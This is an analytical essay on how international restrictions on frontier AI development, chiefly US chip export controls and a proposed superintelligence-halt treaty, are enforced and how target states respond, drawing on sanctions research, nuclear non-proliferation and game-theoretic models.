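# Enforcing international restrictions on AI development, and how the targets respond

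## Who enforces AI restrictions, and what the targets can do in return

International restrictions on AI development are rules, set by one state or several jointly, that limit who may build the most capable AI systems or obtain the equipment to build them. The states that jointly impose such a restriction and act against violators form an enforcement coalition. The target is the state or company whose AI development they mean to limit. Goods and computing may also pass through a third country, which is neither in the coalition nor its target. Malaysia and Singapore are current examples, since US officials see a risk that chips shipped there end up serving China.

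No broad coalition enforces restrictions on AI development. The closest equivalent is the export controls that the United States began in October 2022 to keep advanced computing chips, and the equipment for making them, from China. Some US allies have adopted some similar controls. We have to infer how a wider scheme would fare from those controls, from research on economic sanctions, from nuclear non-proliferation and from formal models. The evidence on who restricts whom, and how, comes from the chip controls, one detailed draft treaty and the public record of US–China talks.

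### Two aims that share the same tools

The US chip controls are meant to hold back a rival, China, and US officials have been fairly open about that. In a 2024 release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, described the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary of the December 2024 update by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. American companies remain free to build what they like, and BIS (2026) says it is committed to spreading American AI technology around the world for legitimate commercial use.

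A universal halt would serve a different purpose but use many of the same measures, and could include an identical ban on selling a certain chip to a certain country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop everyone, themselves included, from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group which holds that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. Its proposed enforcement measures include export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt a project.

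The chip controls target China and exempt the United States, whereas under the draft treaty both countries would give up the race and China would help enforce the restrictions against anyone who continued. Motive is a poor guide to which kind of scheme a restriction belongs to, because safety can also be an argument for holding a rival back. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, in remarks carried by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scher and colleagues list racing ahead while slowing opponents among the strategies that others have proposed against AI risk, and they reject it.

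A policy of delay can tolerate more leakage than a halt can. If China obtains a tenth of the chips it wants, delay has mostly worked. Advocates of a halt see far less margin, because one project that reaches superintelligence would defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, they think the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years. These rough figures measure the time to reach the existing frontier, and the distance from there to superintelligence is unknown. Even with that uncertainty, a halt needs to cover countries that a policy of delay could ignore.

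A target also gets something different for obeying. A state on the receiving end of a policy of delay gains little by cooperating, since it stays behind, which is the point. A state that joins a halt receives an assurance that its rivals have stopped as well, and the draft would add security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Other things being equal, one would expect a halt to meet less resistance. But the target has to believe in it. A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence could easily take a universal halt for a way of freezing the present ranking, and from where it stands the chip ban looks the same in both cases. (Washington would have the opposite complaint: Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the US lead.)

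How a target reads the enforcers' intentions matters beyond chips. At a Richard Nixon Foundation event in Washington at the start of December 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Colby was talking about US strategy in general, and a Chinese official could take either statement as the one that guides US policy.

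### What there is to withhold

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. These chips provide compute, the processing capacity developers use to train and run models. Enforcers can withhold compute more easily than any other input because chips are physical, expensive and very hard to make, while software and ideas are easy to copy. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product.

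| Stage | What happens there | Who supplies it | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out a processor suited to AI work | Nvidia leads; AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips | Partly |
| Lithography | Machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns | Yes |
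| Fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into chips | TSMC of Taiwan makes most leading AI chips; Samsung and Intel are its nearest rivals | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it | Yes |
| Data centres | Operators house, power and cool the chips | Many companies in many countries | No |
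| Cloud rental | Operators sell computing time over the internet | A few very large US companies and a long tail of smaller ones | No |
| Model weights | Training produces a file of numbers that determines how the model behaves | Few developers train leading models, but anyone who has the file can copy it, and some developers publish theirs | No |
| Researchers | People devise the algorithms and training methods | Universities and companies across the world | No |

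The chokepoints are early in the supply chain. Once chips are running in a data centre, enforcers have to deal with many owners, landlords and tenants, most of whom are doing nothing objectionable. Nearly everything in the table is a dual-use input, a good or skill with both permitted civilian uses and restricted ones. For example, the chips that train a frontier model also run shopping recommendations.

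US controls follow the same geography. They began with finished chips and the means of making them. The December 2024 update added eight entries to the US control list and revised eight more, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and the related software and technology, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad using specified American technology, software or equipment. The rule lets Washington claim authority over, for example, a chip made in a Taiwanese factory and bought by a Malaysian company.

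Allies matter because the United States does not control every chokepoint. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important foreign makers of chipmaking equipment, have required their own export licences for some of that equipment since 2023. Allied controls still fall well short of a common policy, and the AI Diffusion Rule showed some of the strain. The United States issued the rule in January 2025, creating a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on certain model weights. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the remaining provisions, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

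Scher and colleagues doubt that controlling chips would be enough to enforce a halt. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so their draft also restricts some AI research. That would require policing the most dispersed stage of AI development. They also warn that the chokepoints may weaken the longer governments wait.

### Enforcement and the replies to it

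Denial means withholding an input that the target needs. The standard example is refusing an export licence for a chip. Punishment imposes a penalty, such as a sanction or a fine, without directly stopping the project, so a target willing to accept the penalty can carry on. Disruption damages or disables the project by cyber or physical means.

In practice, withholding chips depends partly on the threat of punishment. The United States can keep a chip from a Chinese laboratory only if sellers, shippers and data-centre operators cooperate, and they cooperate partly because BIS can fine them or cut off their own supplies. A reseller in a third country, for example, weighs a possible penalty against the profit from a sale. Research on whether penalties deter is therefore relevant even to a policy that aims only to withhold chips.

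The target's simplest response is to comply. Under a treaty, this would mean stopping or limiting the forbidden work. Under the chip controls, Chinese laboratories comply by doing without the restricted chips. Nobody has ordered them to stop building AI, so they can continue with whatever else they have.

Evasion means obtaining a restricted input by breaking the rule, as when a smuggler ships chips under a false description. A legal workaround means getting the benefit of the input in a way the rule does not yet cover. Substitution means that the target replaces the input with one it makes itself, or redesigns its work to need less of it. For example, a Chinese laboratory might train on Huawei chips, or find a way to train a comparable model on half as many Nvidia chips.

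All of those responses concern the target's own supply. The target retaliates when it responds to enforcement by harming the enforcers, for instance by withholding a mineral their factories need. Either side escalates when it moves to a more severe kind of action or extends the conflict into a new area. A trade dispute that spreads to cyberattacks has escalated, regardless of which side launched the first one. An enforcer that goes from refusing licences to sabotage has also escalated, even if the target did nothing new.

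Targets combine these responses, and a target is often several actors with different interests. A Chinese AI company wants the best chips it can get this year, while its government may care more about having a domestic chip industry in ten years and may be willing to make the company wait.

### Two cases at the boundary

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still use one remotely. US rules required a licence for shipping such chips to about 40 countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that they also required one for supplying any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the delivery took place, so setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia would not have helped. But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the chips and sell the Chinese company time on them over the internet, because the export rules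 governed the movement of chips and the company never received any.

On the definitions above, that is a legal workaround. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to supply data centres that rent out computing to Chinese companies on a large scale, so the same arrangement without a licence can now amount to evasion. Morrison Foerster's lawyers report that the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. If those assertions stand, some deployments that the data centres and their customers thought were lawful were breaches. In its announcement, BIS spoke of stopping restrictions from being "circumvented", a word that covers both lawful and unlawful routes.

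Whether an action is labeled a workaround or evasion matters in practice, because enforcers respond to a workaround by writing a new rule and to evasion by investigating people. A company that believed it was acting legally and is then investigated may also conclude that complying with the next rule offers little protection.

The other hard case involves a chip that Chinese buyers are allowed to buy. By Bessent's account, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip they can obtain under US licence, yet they are ordering hardly any. He attributed this to China's effort to build "their own chip stack", and added that he thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. Refusing a permitted chip is not compliance, since no US rule requires it, and there is nothing to evade or work around. The low orders could therefore be either substitution, if Beijing is steering buyers towards domestic chips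 to give its own makers a market, or retaliation, if it is depriving an American company of revenue to extract a concession.

If the refusal to buy is retaliation, it should stop when the enforcers ease the restrictions, whereas substitution should continue regardless. Washington eased them somewhat by licensing the H200, and the orders still did not come, which points to substitution. If Bessent were the only source, I would not put it more strongly than that, because he had a policy to defend. A buyer who expects Washington to withdraw its permission next year also has reason to hold off, whatever Beijing wants.

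### The position in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits how capable an AI system a state or company may build. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, judge such an agreement close to impossible under present conditions. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights and training processes to outsiders. They add that international institutions mostly lack the power to enforce anything against either country. They expect progress only after a serious AI crisis, much as nuclear safety rules followed the Chernobyl disaster.

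The two governments have since begun talks on AI, holding their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. US statements call the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, which is unrelated to the narrower meaning in the draft treaty. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments set the next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily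 News. It is unclear whether that session took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but gives no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. Even if both sides complied fully, the agreement would govern only how armies use AI, not its development. A narrower precedent is the November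 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Neither leader is offering much more. Trump said at the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

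Military contacts have grown in the meantime. Working groups on crisis communication and on accidents at sea both met in November, and at the start of December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. The chip controls have continued throughout, and BIS released its rule on rented computing three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

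## What decides whether a target complies or resists

Enforcement provokes a response only if the target would not have responded that way without it. China was already subsidising its chip industry before the US chip controls began, so the controls can at most have provoked an increase in that effort. Measuring the increase means estimating what Beijing would have spent without the controls. Compliance is hard to attribute to enforcement for the same reason, since a state that never wanted a frontier AI project can obey a ban on one without changing its plans.

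The evidence on how targets decide comes from economic sanctions, nuclear non-proliferation and formal models.

### Why successful threats are hard to see

Sanctions succeed in about 30 per cent of cases, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), which funds research on violence. They have done worse against nuclear weapons programmes, working in three of the 22 cases where they were imposed on a programme already under way. Matthew Fuhrmann draws the nuclear figures from the political scientist Nicholas Miller's book on US nuclear policy, which he reviews in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

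That count leaves out the threats that worked. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that a rational leader weighs the risk of sanctions before starting a weapons programme. If the threat is credible, a state that depends heavily on the United States for trade and protection never starts, so it never appears on a list of sanctioned states. The states that start anyway are mostly those with little to lose. This selection effect keeps the successes off the list. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by such a list to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets, without counting the drivers who slowed down.

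Miller dates the credible threat to the late 1970s, when Congress wrote nuclear sanctions into law and Washington began imposing them regularly. His statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 support the argument. But Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict what they sold, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of US threats. Fuhrmann wonders whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, accounts for some of the effect Miller attributes to those threats, although Miller gets a similar result when he controls for treaty membership.

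If targets anticipate sanctions, imposed sanctions should work mainly when they surprise the target. Fuhrmann finds two kinds of surprise in Miller's cases. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American threat was credible, and gave in once it was. Iraq and, at least for a time, Iran backed down after facing broader sanctions than they had expected.

The argument is easy to abuse because anyone can claim that a threat prevented something that never happened. Obama administration officials later said they had deterred Russia from widening its war in Ukraine by threatening to cut its banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. An essay hosted by Tufts University says the claim is difficult to verify and any such deterrence was short-lived. Miller's case is stronger because he can compare states that had much to lose with states that had little.

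### A simple model of the decision

A small model helps to keep track of what the target is weighing. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

| | Meaning | Looser enforcement | Tighter enforcement | Tighter, with a bigger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the project to the target | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| p | Chance that the project succeeds under the restriction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
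| S | Cost of sanctions | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| e | Cost of evading | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| k | Cost of retaliating | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| r | Chance that retaliation gets the restriction lifted | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | What compliance earns | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Evade** | pV − S − e | 5 | −30 | 150 |
| **Retaliate** | [r + (1−r)p]V − (1−r)S − k | 17 | −32.5 | 219.5 |
| **Comply** | B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A target that evades gets V with probability p, and it bears the sanctions and the expense of smuggling whether or not it succeeds. A target that retaliates loses k. With probability r the enforcers give in, and the target gets all of V and escapes the sanctions. Otherwise it is left with the restricted project and the sanctions. In the looser case, retaliation is worth 58 − 21 − 20 = 17, more than evading or complying. Tighter enforcement makes both evasion and retaliation worse than complying. But if the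 project is worth ten times as much, the target resists again under the same tighter enforcement.

If the government thinks the project would harm it, V is negative and the target complies without any pressure, so enforcement neither provokes nor prevents anything.

Retaliating serves a target better than evading whenever r[(1−p)V + S] is greater than k − e. Harsher sanctions and tighter denial both raise the left-hand side, because the target then gains more from getting the restriction lifted. Tightening can therefore turn a determined smuggler into a retaliator, unless the enforcers also convince it that they will not back down.

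Governments may not reason like this at all. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested a well-known bargaining model in which an enforcer does not know whether its target is weak or tough, and weak targets sometimes bluff. The model predicts, for example, that enforcers should impose sanctions less often when the sanctions would hurt more, because a target that holds out against a very painful threat is probably tough. The data did not support the predictions they tested. Governments seemed to take little notice of each other, at least in the way the theory requires. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that researchers should study sanctions as law enforcement, with companies adjusting to the rules. They still accept that threats often work, so the selection effect still holds as a pattern, but its explanation is less certain than Miller's account implies.

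### Expecting the next dispute

Drezner (1999) opens *The Sanctions Paradox* by asking why economic pressure on Israel worked when harsher sanctions on Iraq did not. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 for invading Kuwait. They cost the country about half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein held on to Kuwait until an army drove him out. In 1991 the United States began withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli voters removed the government that refused to stop building, and its successor agreed to a freeze.

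He argues that a target considers its next dispute with the same enforcer. If it concedes to an adversary, it gives something up now and enters the next dispute weaker and with a reputation for yielding. An ally expects fewer such disputes, so it can consider only what it gives up now. Governments therefore sanction adversaries readily but gain little, and they seldom sanction allies, though they get good results when they do. In the model, expecting conflict lowers B, perhaps below zero.

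Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) used 842 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1971 and 2000 to test 18 factors that earlier studies had credited with making sanctions work. They ran a regression for every possible combination of the factors, more than 262,000, to see which effects held regardless of which other factors were included. High costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably associated with success. Whether the two states were allies or long-standing rivals had no systematic effect.

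That weakens Drezner's claim but doesn't refute it, because the two studies measure different things. Drezner explains the size of the concession, while Bapat and colleagues count a case as a success if the target gave in, even partly, or reached a negotiated settlement. They therefore score a token concession the same as a surrender. Fuhrmann and Drezner also disagree about Iraq. Fuhrmann says it backed down over its weapons programme after sanctions, whereas Drezner, writing in 1999, thought it had yielded only when someone also threatened force.

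If Drezner is right, coercion is poorly suited to the United States and China, because each expects years of disputes with the other. A universal halt might ease the problem if China believed in it, because a concession would then shift the balance between them less.

### Domestic politics

Sanctions fall on a country's population and companies, but its government decides how to respond, and it may suffer very differently from them. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation reports that sanctioned governments typically become more repressive, partly to put down protests caused by hardship and partly to show other countries that they are as strong as ever. Drezner thought that sanctions had, if anything, strengthened Saddam's hold on Iraq.

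In the wider data, democracies do not give way more easily than other targets, though the Israeli case might suggest they would, since voters can remove a leader who brings sanctions on them. Bapat and colleagues found that threats against democracies were, if anything, less likely to succeed, and that democracy made no clear difference once sanctions were in place. Political instability in the target had no systematic effect either.

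Enforcers have tried to get around this by aiming sanctions at decision-makers, for example by freezing officials' assets. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner, 2011), a review of the research, found that these "smart" sanctions solved many of the political problems that blanket trade bans had caused, but it found no systematic evidence that they get better results from the target.

Chip controls also benefit some people in the target country. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia is a potential customer for Huawei. Officials who have spent a decade trying to build a domestic chip industry may assign a low value to S, or even see the restriction as help.

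### The size of the demand

A state loses little by giving up a project it has not started, but stopping one already running means writing off the money spent, disappointing the people who built it and backing down in public. This fits the nuclear record, in which threats seem to have kept dependent states from starting programmes, while sanctions rarely stopped one already under way.

The United States and China are both well into developing frontier AI, and most other countries have no frontier project at all. A coalition led by those two could expect its threats to work best on the countries with the least to give up, judging by the nuclear precedent. The two powers would be much harder targets if they had not joined. Compliance also depends heavily on what the rule prohibits, because a laboratory gives up less by forgoing a training run larger than any yet attempted than by shutting down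 what it already has.

The sanctions data are of limited help here. Bapat and colleagues count ending weapons proliferation as a high-stakes demand, a category that would surely include halting superintelligence. They report that high-stakes demands made success somewhat less likely across all cases, but reliably more likely among threats alone. Because the effect changes direction, it can't support a firm conclusion. Measures restricting exports to the target did worse than others, mainly at the threat stage, which is a more awkward result for chip controls, though the strength of this finding depends on which other factors are included in the calculation.

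Enforcers often add demands during a dispute. Miller (2019) advises against this in nuclear disputes and recommends prioritising the weapons programme over other issues, even if that sometimes means lifting sanctions imposed for different reasons. This advice would be hard to follow with China, whose dispute with Washington over chips is linked to trade, minerals and Taiwan.

### Assurance and inducements

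A target complies to end the pressure, so it has to believe that complying will end it. Suppose it puts the chance of this at q. If the enforcers keep their word, it receives B, and if they do not, it continues to bear S despite complying. Compliance is now worth qB − (1−q)S. In the tighter case from the table, the target complies only if q is above about 27 per cent; otherwise it goes back to evading.

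At q = 0 the sanctions do not affect the target's decision, however severe they are, because the target expects to suffer S whatever it does. It carries on whenever pV is greater than e. The chip controls come close to this case, because it is hard to think of anything China could do that would remove Washington's reason for holding it back.

Lifting sanctions may also fail to restore the target's old position. Morgan and Kobayashi describe targets that would yield to a threat of sanctions but resist once sanctions begin, because most of the damage is done by then and lifting them would bring little relief. They exclude such targets from the model they tested, arguing that no sensible enforcer would design such sanctions. Chip controls may work this way unintentionally. A laboratory that has spent two years rewriting its software for Huawei chips gains less from renewed access to Nvidia's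 than it lost when the controls cut off that access.

Enforcers can also raise B by offering something. Andrew Coe, writing in the same roundtable as Fuhrmann, disputes Miller's view that inducements work less well than sanctions. He argues that an inducement is a sanction in reverse and should work under matching conditions, when it is generous and credible. American offers failed with France and Pakistan because both governments expected to receive the benefits even if they kept their nuclear programmes. Similarly, if Washington licenses the H200 chip to Chinese buyers regardless of what Beijing does about its laboratories, the licence gives Beijing no reason to restrain them.

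Bapat and colleagues found that inducements helped when enforcers offered them alongside a threat, but had no clear effect after sanctions began. They suspect another selection effect, in which targets open to persuasion accept the offer early and only the stubborn ones go on to face sanctions.

South Korea and Taiwan are the encouraging cases, since both gave up nuclear programmes in the 1970s under American pressure. Both relied on the United States for their security, so Washington could threaten to withdraw support it already gave, and they could keep that support by complying. They were also American partners who expected few quarrels with Washington. Miller's argument from dependence and Drezner's from expected conflict therefore both predict that they would comply, so we cannot use these cases to decide between the two arguments. The same threat is not available against China, which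 has no such protector.

Two later bargains went less well for the states that made them. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the leader who had agreed to the deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Elizabeth Saunders, who introduces the roundtable, sees the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by the other political party.

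In the 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, but no such law backed the promise of relief for Iran. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and substantial, and supporting it with government export credits and clear guidance to companies on what business is legal once the sanctions end. A promise of chips or computing in exchange for restraint would need at least as much support, because US chip policy has been changing from year to year.

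### What superintelligence is worth to the target

The analysis so far has taken V as given, and V outweighs the other terms in the model. Advocates of a halt often argue that a government that understood superintelligence would put V below zero, in which case little enforcement would be necessary.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence threatens survival even under the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that states are rational, well informed and care most about their own survival. Under these assumptions, a rival that saw it was about to lose would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be ruinous if its makers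 lost control of it, and the sudden leap in ability needed for a decisive advantage would make control hardest. If they kept control, whoever directed the system could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma as people usually describe it. Each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and races only out of fear that the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it sees a better than one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspection could be far from perfect and still give enough assurance. They think the prospect of war might be enough to enforce restrictions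 once leaders understood the danger.

Another example in the same paper shows how much this depends on the payoffs. Suppose that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A government that cares only about survival goes ahead, because that carries the smaller risk. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build the system, which is a very different standard from one in nine. Both standards apply to rational states that recognise the danger. Enforcement matters a great deal in the second case, because strict enforcement against China would give the United States that confidence.

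The argument also does not apply to some governments. A government that expects AI to bring gradual economic gains, with no sudden military leap, does not accept the premises and has ordinary reasons to keep building. And the danger that superintelligence would concentrate power at home is unlikely to deter a ruler who would hold that power.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a state would have to fear losing control of AI before halting served its own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, two states, one ahead and one behind, each choose once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.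 Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down.

A safe win is worth 1. The loser gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. C is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. The last ingredient, σ, stands for uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and the higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed helps. Write L for a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, s for the safety of racing (here 0.85) and b for the boost from racing, (1−s)/σ. A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if

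C ≥ [W/(1−s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × L − 1

and a state whose rival is racing should pause anyway if

C ≥ [sW/(1−s)] × (e^b − 1) × L − 1

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following values of C, measured against a safe win worth 1.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
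| Evenly matched, smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | At any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, the two states race if both put the cost below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, where either racing or pausing can last. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize and more uncertainty both make pausing easier, as the next two rows illustrate.

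The last two rows matter most for enforcement. At a cost of 3, for example, both states regard a catastrophe as three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does, but the laggard races, because racing against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. Although both states fear a catastrophe this much, someone else still has to restrain the laggard, and in practice that would often be a country outside the original bargain.

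A pause in this model is also milder than the halt in the draft treaty. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely in the end, so neither gives up the chance of winning. An indefinite ban would remove that chance, and the formulas do not show whether states would accept that. The authors expect that adding more countries would make a stable pause less likely. They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing expert letters, opinion polls, and two events from 2023, the safety summit in Britain and Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his hostility to international regulation of AI makes the trend among governments look much less steady than the trend in opinion polls.

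If a government sees superintelligence mainly as a decisive prize, neither argument applies, and V is 1,000, as in the last column of the first table. Evasion would be pointless if the coalition could cut off every chip and drive p to zero. But retaliation would still be worth 39.5, against 10 for complying, because the target would gain so much from a one-in-ten chance of making the enforcers give way. It would comply only if it put that chance below about 7 per cent. Even perfect denial therefore fails against such a government unless it also believes that the coalition will hold together.

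## Whether a broader coalition meets less resistance

A target that expects the coalition to collapse can wait, or retaliate in the hope of speeding it up. Adding members could make a collapse look more or less likely.

Supporters of a broader coalition argue that each new member removes one more place to buy the restricted good. The cost of lost trade is spread across more countries, and the target finds it harder to dismiss a widely supported rule as one rival's grab for advantage, so evasion and retaliation should become less attractive. Sceptics reply that a bigger group has more weak members for the target to pressure. It may have to soften its rules to suit the most reluctant members, and the profit from breaking the rules grows as more countries follow them. A target that faces most of the world may also feel encircled and decide it has little left to lose.

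Researchers have tested several of these claims on economic sanctions, and they have a few cases of technology controls to compare. No US–China coalition against AI projects has existed, so any forecast about one is inference.

### Fewer suppliers and shared costs

Breadth matters most for goods that many countries make. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) cites a result from trade theory: when a good is easy to replace, a country can worsen its target's terms of trade only if it has more than half of the capacity to make that good. Few countries have that much, so most need partners. Advanced chips are an exception, because a handful of economies control the chokepoints. Once those economies have joined, another member adds almost nothing on the supply side, though it may close a route for resale.

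In *Brothers in arms*, Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2024) estimated how much coalitions added to the effect of the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2014. They measured how much the sanctions had raised the cost of trade in each industry, then put those costs into a model of the world economy in which countries buy each good from the cheapest supplier. Changing which countries impose sanctions in the model changes which other trading partners Iran or Russia can turn to.

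The main results below come from the journal *Economic Policy*'s own summary, *The value of coalitions*. The figures for overall losses come from a university release, *Economists reveal the costs of sanctions* (Bartsch 2024).

| | Iran, 2012 | Russia, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the target's economy | 1.9% | 1.44% |
| Increase in the target's loss from joint rather than separate action | 20.2% | 12% |
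| Increase in the target's loss if China had joined | Nearly 75% | About 22% |
| Actual loss as a share of what the same measures would cause if every country joined | 38.9% | 57.8% |
| Actual loss as a share of what the same coalition would cause with a total embargo | 47% | 16.3% |
| Transfers needed to equalise the members' losses | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |

The second row compares what each member's sanctions do alone with what they add when that member joins last, according to an earlier account of the study published by CEPR, a network of economists. Sanctions therefore do more damage when other countries have already joined, because the target has fewer places left to go. That supports the argument about suppliers. The size of the effect is less certain, since the same earlier account put the increase at only 4.5 per cent for Iran and 9.3 per cent for Russia. (Bartsch's release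 also repeats an older figure of $591 million for the Iranian transfers.)

Economists disagree about the effects of China joining a coalition against Russia. In the model Chowdhry and colleagues use in their 2023 working paper, China's participation hurts Russia a good deal and costs China very little. They acknowledge that another team, using a different trade model, found almost the reverse, with little extra harm to Russia and much higher costs for China and the allied countries.

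The fourth and fifth rows are relevant to the worry about weaker terms. Russia would have lost about 1.7 times as much if every country had applied the existing measures, and about six times as much if the existing members had stopped all trade with it. Softening the sanctions to recruit more members could therefore easily have reduced Russia's losses. For Iran, which already faced a broad embargo, wider membership would have added slightly more to its losses than stricter measures. Whether weaker terms are worth accepting to gain members depends on how much the current members still sell to the target.

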